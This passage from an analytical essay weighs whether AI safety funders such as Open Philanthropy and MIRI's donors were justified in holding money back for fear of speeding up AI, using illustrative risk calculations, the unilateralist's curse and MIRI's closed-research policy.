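The growth since 2024 also supports the staffing explanation. A lost day of preparation probably matters more now than it did in 2016, so a funder held back by the fear of speeding up AI should have become more cautious. Instead, Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024, and about 70 people there now work on AI safety. Berger attributed the expansion to better research opportunities and stronger evidence of danger. He did not cite the small size of safety funding relative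 to the industry's own spending, though that may mean it can hardly change the pace of AI.

### Funders who considered the effect on AI's pace

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI policy and later sat on Anthropic's board, came closest at the time to citing the risk of speeding up AI. In late 2020 he wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that his team often didn't prioritise a goal if it was unsure whether achieving it would do good or harm. One of his examples was faster AI development, which might help by making countries richer and more cooperative, or do harm by leaving less time to make AI safe.

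His calculation starts with a $1 million grant that has a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant instead has a 30 percent chance of doing nothing and a 30 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 10 units, at $100,000 each. The grant still does good on average, but a funder that will pay at most $50,000 per unit would turn it down.

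Several months later Muehlhauser wrote that since about 2015 his team had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as quickly as it wanted. He blamed this partly on not knowing which goals were worth pursuing. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other experienced people, he found very little agreement even on whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk. The other causes he gave were a shortage of people who shared his team's concern for the long-term future and the difficulty of designing useful research projects for people who did not.

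This is good evidence that uncertainty about whether grants would do good or harm slowed some funding for policy work. It is much weaker evidence of a fear of speeding up AI, because Muehlhauser was not sure that faster AI would be bad. He was mostly asking which policies to support, and he saw the slow spending as a problem to solve. His team funded research on which goals were worth pursuing, as well as careers advice and training for promising people, though training is one way safety money can speed up AI.

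A grant evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund listed eight ways an alignment grant can backfire. One was that the research "advances capabilities, either directly or indirectly". Another was that it makes AI somewhat safer, so labs feel free to move faster and end up taking more risk. Others included wasting other researchers' time, supporting someone with bad judgement, and preventing a small accident that would have alarmed the world into acting. The evaluator still thought that funding promising alignment research was probably better than not funding it, because if nobody advanced alignment, capabilities would almost certainly outpace it. The evaluator accepted that safety research might bring a misaligned AI somewhat sooner, but found it hard to see how it would predictably make one more likely.

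Tallinn wrote in 2025 that sign uncertainty (not knowing whether a grant will do good or harm) "sucks" and comes up repeatedly when the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators debate grants. He did not say that it had stopped any particular grant. When Remmelt Ellen asked why evaluators in some rounds could not make all the grants they wanted, Tallinn cited the difficulty of selling his shares and the price of cryptocurrency.

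Wei Dai's decision not to invest in Anthropic in 2021 can't explain why foundations were slow to fund safety research. He declined because he thought the company's work would add to the danger, but he was a private individual deciding whether to buy shares in a lab, and he did not announce his decision at the time.

Funders seldom publish their reasons for rejecting an application, so fear of speeding up AI may have led to some refusals that outsiders don't know about. Open Philanthropy's staff knew that speeding up technology can be dangerous. In 2023 they launched a programme to promote scientific innovation "without unduly increasing risks from emerging technology", and by then Karnofsky was describing faster AI as a downside. But the organisation also published long accounts of its own slowness, and Berger attributed it to a failed search for a senior employee. He didn't mention the risk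 of speeding up AI, although that would have been a more flattering explanation.

### Why motives matter less than effects

The risk of speeding up AI could justify slow spending even if no funder had that risk in mind at the time. Suppose a funder ignored a training programme in 2019 because no one had time to assess it, and one of the students would have gone on to speed up a frontier lab by months. The delay did good by accident. Whether slow spending helped therefore depends on what the missing grants would have done.

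The reason a funder spent slowly matters in judging it. A funder that spent slowly because it could not hire deserves no credit for foresight, and its slowness is not evidence that well-informed people in 2016 thought safety grants would speed up AI too much.

A funder's reason for spending slowly also affects which grants it doesn't make. Suppose there are ten possible grants. Two would each add 0.02 percentage points of risk by speeding up AI, and the other eight would each remove 0.01. Making all ten would remove 0.04 points of risk. A funder who fears faster AI and can recognise the two bad grants would refuse only those, which would remove 0.08 points. A funder who is short of staff and makes five grants without considering their effect on AI's pace would remove 0.02 points on average. Making fewer grants in this second way would help only if the ten together did more harm than good.

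Open Philanthropy spent slowly, but it did not choose its grants to avoid speeding up AI. It gave $30 million to a frontier lab while it was still wary of policy work that might have slowed AI down. Anyone who defends its slow spending as protection against faster AI has to show that the grants it never made would have been harmful on average, even though nobody withheld them for that reason.

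## Whether fear of speeding up AI justified holding money back

Funders did not spend slowly because they feared speeding up AI, but that fear could still show that they were right to. A defence of this kind needs four claims to be true together:

1. Much of the safety spending that funders held back had a real chance of speeding up AI.
2. The harm from that speed-up could have matched the benefit of the spending.
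3. Funders could not have avoided the harm by choosing grants carefully or attaching terms to them.
4. Waiting would bring better knowledge or better opportunities.

If early safety funding was unlikely to speed up AI, or would have sped it up only slightly, funders had little reason to hold money back. If they could have prevented the speed-up by choosing grants carefully, they should have refused the dangerous grants and made the rest. And if nothing relevant would change while they waited, they would face the same decision later.

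### Which kinds of spending could speed up AI

The sizes below are the rough estimates from the earlier cases, with the usual illustrative assumptions.

| Kind of spending | How it could speed up AI | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for a frontier lab | Pays for researchers and computing power | 4 days to 3 weeks for the $30 million to OpenAI |
| Technical research close to products | Makes AI systems more useful, which attracts investment | 1 to 2 weeks for RLHF |
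| Training and careers advice | Some graduates take capabilities jobs | Little from most people, perhaps months from a very few |
| Theory | Gives capabilities researchers new ideas, perhaps years later | No known case |
| Policy research and advocacy | Publicity attracts competitors | Probably none, or a delay |

Giving money to an AI lab is the clearest way a funder could speed up AI, and it made up nearly two thirds of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety between 2015 and 2017. The fear of speeding up AI therefore applies more to the money it spent in those years than to the money it held back. Berger later wished he had expanded spending on technical research sooner, and that research ranges from work as commercial as RLHF to work that no company would pay for.

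Policy spending can also backfire. If it provokes a strong enough backlash, governments could make it easier to develop AI faster. Berger wrote that a well-organised lobby against AI safety regulation emerged in 2024, and he wondered whether safety advocates had overreached. He thought the first version of a Californian bill had mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. But a funder can reduce this risk by choosing better proposals, and most AI safety policy is meant to slow dangerous development or make it more careful.

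### When the harm outweighs the benefit

Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety by the end of 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that it had given twice as much and that the second $336 million had removed 0.3 percentage points of risk. If getting powerful AI a year sooner adds two percentage points of risk, which is also an illustrative figure, the extra money would have reduced risk overall as long as it brought powerful AI forward by less than 55 days.

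| Speed-up | Risk added | Total effect of the extra $336 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days (Christiano, on his own work) | 0.02 points | 0.28 points of good |
| 18 days (a tenth of Greenblatt's lowest figure) | 0.1 points | 0.2 points of good |
| 6 months (Greenblatt's lowest figure, for safety-minded staff at OpenAI) | 1 point | 0.7 points of harm |

Whether the risk of speeding up AI justified holding money back depends on which estimate of the speed-up applies. Christiano's estimate is for one researcher and is probably too low for $336 million of spending, while Greenblatt's is for people whom OpenAI paid and is probably too high. If safety funders were responsible for a tenth of the speed-up Greenblatt estimated, the extra spending would still have done good.

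The extra money looks worse if each lost day is more dangerous. At the AI Futures Project's rate of nearly 0.1 point a day, it could speed up AI by only three days before doing more harm than good. But that rate assumes that catastrophe is likely, which would also give safety work more risk to remove. If the benefit of safety work grew in proportion, the limit would still be 55 days.

The harm from spending faster could have matched the benefit, which is enough to take the fear seriously. But this would have happened only if the extra money's effect on AI progress had been closer to that of the group that built GPT-3 than to that of most safety researchers.

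### Choosing grants and setting terms

Suppose the extra $336 million would have brought powerful AI forward by 60 days, just enough to make the spending harmful overall. Suppose also that a fifth of the money went to labs and to research close to products, and that this share caused 50 of the 60 days but only a fifth of the reduction in risk. A funder who withheld that share would have spent $269 million, which would have removed 0.24 points of risk and added about 0.05 by speeding up AI.

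Funders can avoid dangerous grants only if they can recognise them in advance. Ben Hoffman objected to the OpenAI grant in the year Open Philanthropy made it, so the danger of funding a lab was visible at the time. The danger of funding RLHF was harder to recognise. Oliver Habryka recalled in early 2023 that he had spent two years telling people that the method was removing an obstacle to selling AI products, and that many of them, including Christiano, had disagreed. A funder who could not settle that dispute could still have asked whether companies would soon pay for the research themselves, and funded something else if so.

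Choosing grants carefully helps least with training, because nobody could have identified in advance the student who would persuade a lab to build a much larger model. A funder can favour programmes that teach skills of little commercial use, or that send people to governments and universities, but some risk of speeding up AI will remain.

Conditions on funding work better with small grantees than with labs. Google broke its promise of independent oversight at DeepMind, and investors soon put hundreds of times as much money into OpenAI as Open Philanthropy had given. By contrast, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) put Open Philanthropy's support that year at $4.38 million and MIRI's spending at slightly over $7.4 million. A funder who covers more than half of a group's costs can insist that the group review its results before publishing them.

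Conditions on grants also have drawbacks. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues for unconditional grants to good people, because repeatedly having to justify their work distracts them and makes them worry about how others will judge it. That is a good reason not to demand new proof every year that a project is harmless, but a much weaker objection to a single publication rule that both sides accept at the start.

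### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", a policy no funder had asked for. The institute would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because release had a specific safety benefit.

MIRI's *2018 Update* uses two comparisons to explain the risk that publishing safety research could speed up AI. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible rounding error in a calculation, makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing a safety idea of that kind would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought that a successful theory of safe AI might resemble either one and that it could take many years to find out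 which, so he favoured long delays before releasing anything.

Soares also expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's own work. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and did the outsiders little good. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. But Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism. He wrote that these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier.

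Two years later, Soares wrote that MIRI's main closed project had "largely failed". It had tried to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and control than today's methods. Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory behind the project, and he did not mention secrecy as a possible cause. Because most of the work remains private, outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy policy prevented any speed-up, but research that fell short of its own goals probably contained little that could have sped up AI.

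A small team that Soares advised in 2022 and 2023 provides better evidence about the drawbacks of secrecy. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), Kwa says the team's rules came from a fear that Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking, which was thought to be useful for both safety and capabilities, could spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI. Kwa thought the team had too little evidence for this and should have shared more. Members could not easily separate their own ideas from those of Soares, so before sharing anything they had to discuss at length where each idea had come from. Soares also kept most of his detailed thinking from the team, which made it harder for him to teach them. Kwa eventually discussed the project with Buck Shlegeris, whose criticism was serious enough that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard it earlier.

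Kwa's colleague Jeremy Gillen found the rules basically reasonable and learned a great deal, though he agreed that the team had not solved any part of the problem. Kwa suggested that a group like theirs should work in public until it starts producing impressive results and then go private, since a breakthrough is unlikely to come all at once. The team would then have received criticism earlier. But nobody can take back an idea published while the work still looks harmless, and that was the stage that worried Soares.

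As a rough calculation, suppose a project would reduce risk by 0.1 points if it published everything, and that secrecy would halve this benefit but prevent nine tenths of the speed-up. At the illustrative rate of risk, secrecy is better only if open publication would have brought powerful AI forward by more than about ten days. RLHF may have done that, but it is hard to believe that theoretical work did when, as Soares himself said, machine learning researchers were not using it.

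MIRI's experience is evidence against the claim that funders could limit the danger only by withholding money. Its donors funded years of research, and little of it reached the labs. But they gave up a lot for that protection, which MIRI's research probably needed less than RLHF did.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give a more precise reason for caution in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider an act that affects everyone and that any one of several well-meaning people can carry out alone. If each person relies on their own judgement, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and that person has probably overestimated the benefit. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. One landowner did, thinking a few would do little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large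 areas of farmland.

Suppose a grant's true value is −1, so that it does harm. Ten funders each estimate the value, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A funder approves the grant if the estimate comes out above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. The chance of that is p = 16 percent. The chance that at least one of N funders approves is

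P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With four funders, the chance that at least one makes a harmful grant is about 50 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. The grant will probably go ahead with ten funders even though all of them want to do good, none is biased, and each would usually make the right decision alone.

Funders can reduce this risk without consulting each other by setting a higher bar for grants. Each funder should ask what a grant is likely to be worth if all the others have considered it and said no. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when good and bad projects are equally common, and their values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, the best bar is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With a bar of 1, the chance that at least one of the ten funders approves the harmful grant drops from 82 to 21 percent. Requiring a majority vote would work better, since the harmful grant would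 pass only about once in 500 times. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar by combining several evaluators' valuations of each grant.

All this favours restraint in funding a new lab, because many people could have provided the money, a single large backer might have been enough, and a lab is hard to undo once founded. An investor who was more enthusiastic about Anthropic than Wei Dai and others who had considered it should have treated their doubts as evidence against investing. This remedy is limited, however, because the model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. Venture funds are not, so if worried investors set a higher bar, a lab could lose their endorsement but still raise money from venture funds.

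The curse gives little support to low spending overall. It gets worse as more people are able to act alone, and for most safety projects that number was close to one. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder, and smaller ones were often short of money. For a single funder, raising the bar mainly means rejecting good grants. If a project's true value is +1, a lone funder approves it 84 percent of the time with a bar of zero and only 50 percent of the time with a bar of 1. A funder can learn from other people's refusals only if those people considered the project. Many safety projects went without money because nobody had time to assess them, so their lack of funding isn't evidence of how valuable they were.

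Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse of the curse, in which any one person can block a good project. If ten people must all agree to a project worth +1, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one will refuse. A research centre faces a milder version of this problem if it needs support from several funders, or if its only likely funder has made a mistake.

The curse also depends on people making independent errors. Funders who rely on the same few advisers tend to make the same mistakes. If ten funders all made an identical error, the chance of the harmful grant would fall back to 16 percent, but a vote would no longer reduce it.

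Critics have questioned how far the unilateralist's curse applies. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses the original paper's concession that following its advice throughout history might not have done good on balance, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies had other pressures against acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people often treat the curse as a flaw in collective action, when it applies to those who ignore their own fallibility. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree, which is why they recommend a higher bar for acting alone. Neither criticism does much to justify investing in a new lab without asking why others had refused.

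### Whether it was worth waiting

Waiting did bring some better opportunities. More capable AI systems have made technical safety research more productive, as Berger came to recognise, and Christiano's early follow-up work failed partly because GPT-3 was too weak for it. Unspent money can also grow. An investor who bought Anthropic shares in 2021 could fund several hundred times as much research today, if the shares could be sold. But that return came from owning part of a frontier lab, which is what people worried about backfire most want to avoid. Most of Open Philanthropy's wealth was held elsewhere, and it shrank in 2022.

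The harm from waiting is clearest for training. Suppose a new researcher needs five years to become fully productive, and powerful AI arrives in 2032. That was about the middle estimate in a late 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, which MIRI reported in January 2024. Someone who starts in 2015 would then have 12 fully productive years before powerful AI arrives, and someone who starts in 2022 would have five. If it arrives in 2028 instead, the first would have eight years and the second would have one.

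| Arrival of powerful AI | Productive years, starting in 2015 | Productive years, starting in 2022 | How much more useful each year must be to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 8 | 1 | 8 times |
| 2032 | 12 | 5 | 2.4 times |
| 2045 | 25 | 18 | 1.4 times |

Christiano may well be right that most useful safety work will happen late. That is a reason to train people early, because someone who started in 2015 will still be working then, with more experience.

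Kwa's team worked on some of the hardest problems in the field with little research experience. One member had a master's degree in physics, and by Kwa's account nobody else had done more than a year and a half of research. Kwa's main lesson was that general research experience "is a real thing", and Gillen agreed that more of it would have helped. Open Philanthropy also ran into a shortage of experienced people in 2024, when it could not hire a senior expert to run its technical grants. To have enough experience by then, some of the people it was looking for would have needed funding in about 2015.

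Some research may also have to be done in sequence. Soares argued that researchers cannot clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others, in which case ten people cannot do in one year what one person does in ten. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of such work. Karnofsky had planned Open Philanthropy's slow start in 2016. In 2023, he wrote in *We’re Not Ready* that there was a more than 10 percent chance of transformative AI within a few years. He thought that even decades might not be enough to prepare, partly because good information security takes years to build.

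The opposite view is that understanding can come suddenly. A reader of MIRI's 2024 update pointed out that Einstein solved in a year a problem that physicists had struggled with for decades, because they had the wrong concepts. If alignment is like that, a late start might not be fatal. But the same reader wanted more people to try original approaches, and wrote that only 10 to 20 had done so. Such insights are more likely when more people are looking for them, which requires money for salaries.

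Money given later can also achieve less per dollar. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit at least 25 times as much in 2026 as all effective altruist funders gave in 2019. Berger has a rule for how much less each additional dollar achieves as a field grows. If it held over that range, a dollar in 2019 did as much as $25 would now, unless better opportunities have made up the difference. He applied the rule to a much smaller change, so 25 is probably too high, but opportunities would have to improve a great deal to cancel the effect. In March 2025 he wrote that a central question was whether to advise Moskovitz and Tuna to spend significantly faster, and that the answer depended partly on finding projects that could spend the money quickly and well.

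Waiting has taught funders much less about which grants do harm. Muehlhauser found little agreement about this in 2021, and Tallinn's evaluators were still debating it in 2025. People have learned most of what they know by studying the results of past actions, such as the OpenAI grant and the work on RLHF, so a funder who had given nothing could have learned only from other people's mistakes.

### The case for restraint and the case against it

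The best argument for restraint is that safety funding may do little good and might, in rare cases, do very great harm. MIRI wrote in 2024 that technical research, including its own, had made little progress towards aligning AI systems smarter than people, and that most of the field was avoiding the central difficulties. If that is right, most technical grants have almost no benefit, and even a small speed-up makes them harmful. One exceptional group of researchers may have brought powerful AI forward by months. Conjecture's warning against acceleration and Habryka's suspicion that the safety movement has done harm overall also support restraint. Wei Dai comes closest to applying this argument to donations in general, since he doubts that his own attempts to direct money did any good.

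MIRI was as pessimistic as any of them about technical research, but it kept spending. It made policy and public communication its main work, seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. A funder who shared its doubts could have done the same. That choice would have looked worse in 2018 than in 2023, because until then MIRI had seen more hope in a technical solution than in persuading governments. But a funder who thought governments were not ready to listen could still have paid to train people to advise them later.

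In October 2023, a LessWrong writer who uses the name 307th sharply criticised holding back for fear of speeding up AI. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* accepts that slower AI progress can leave more time to prepare, but argues that delay had become an end in itself. It also argues that the fear was paralysing people who worked on safety, because almost anything can look like a way of speeding up AI. In a later comment, the writer blamed two common biases. People fear making the risk worse more than they hope to make it better, and they feel responsible for what they do but not for what they fail to do.

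Low spending was not a safe choice, because a funder who does not know whether a grant will do good or harm knows just as little about refusing it. If the grant's effect lies between 0.15 points of harm and 0.2 points of good, the effect of refusing it lies between 0.2 points of harm and 0.15 points of good. Christiano also argued that even a successful delay might create an overhang that leads to faster progress later. Soares pointed out in 2018 that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so companies could reach powerful AI by trial and error whether or not anyone had worked out how to control it. When funders held back, the labs kept working, and fewer people outside them were trying to make the result safe.

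The attack goes too far if it means funders should ignore the pace of AI. A grant with uncertain effects can still be bad on average, and a first investment in a lab is harder to undo than a year's delay in making it. Some people also think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one. Dai relied partly on this kind of common-sense ethics when he turned Anthropic down, because he did not want to take part personally in something he thought would increase the danger. That is a reasonable ground for refusing to buy shares in a frontier lab, but a much weaker one for refusing to fund a student's stipend or a policy institute's staff.
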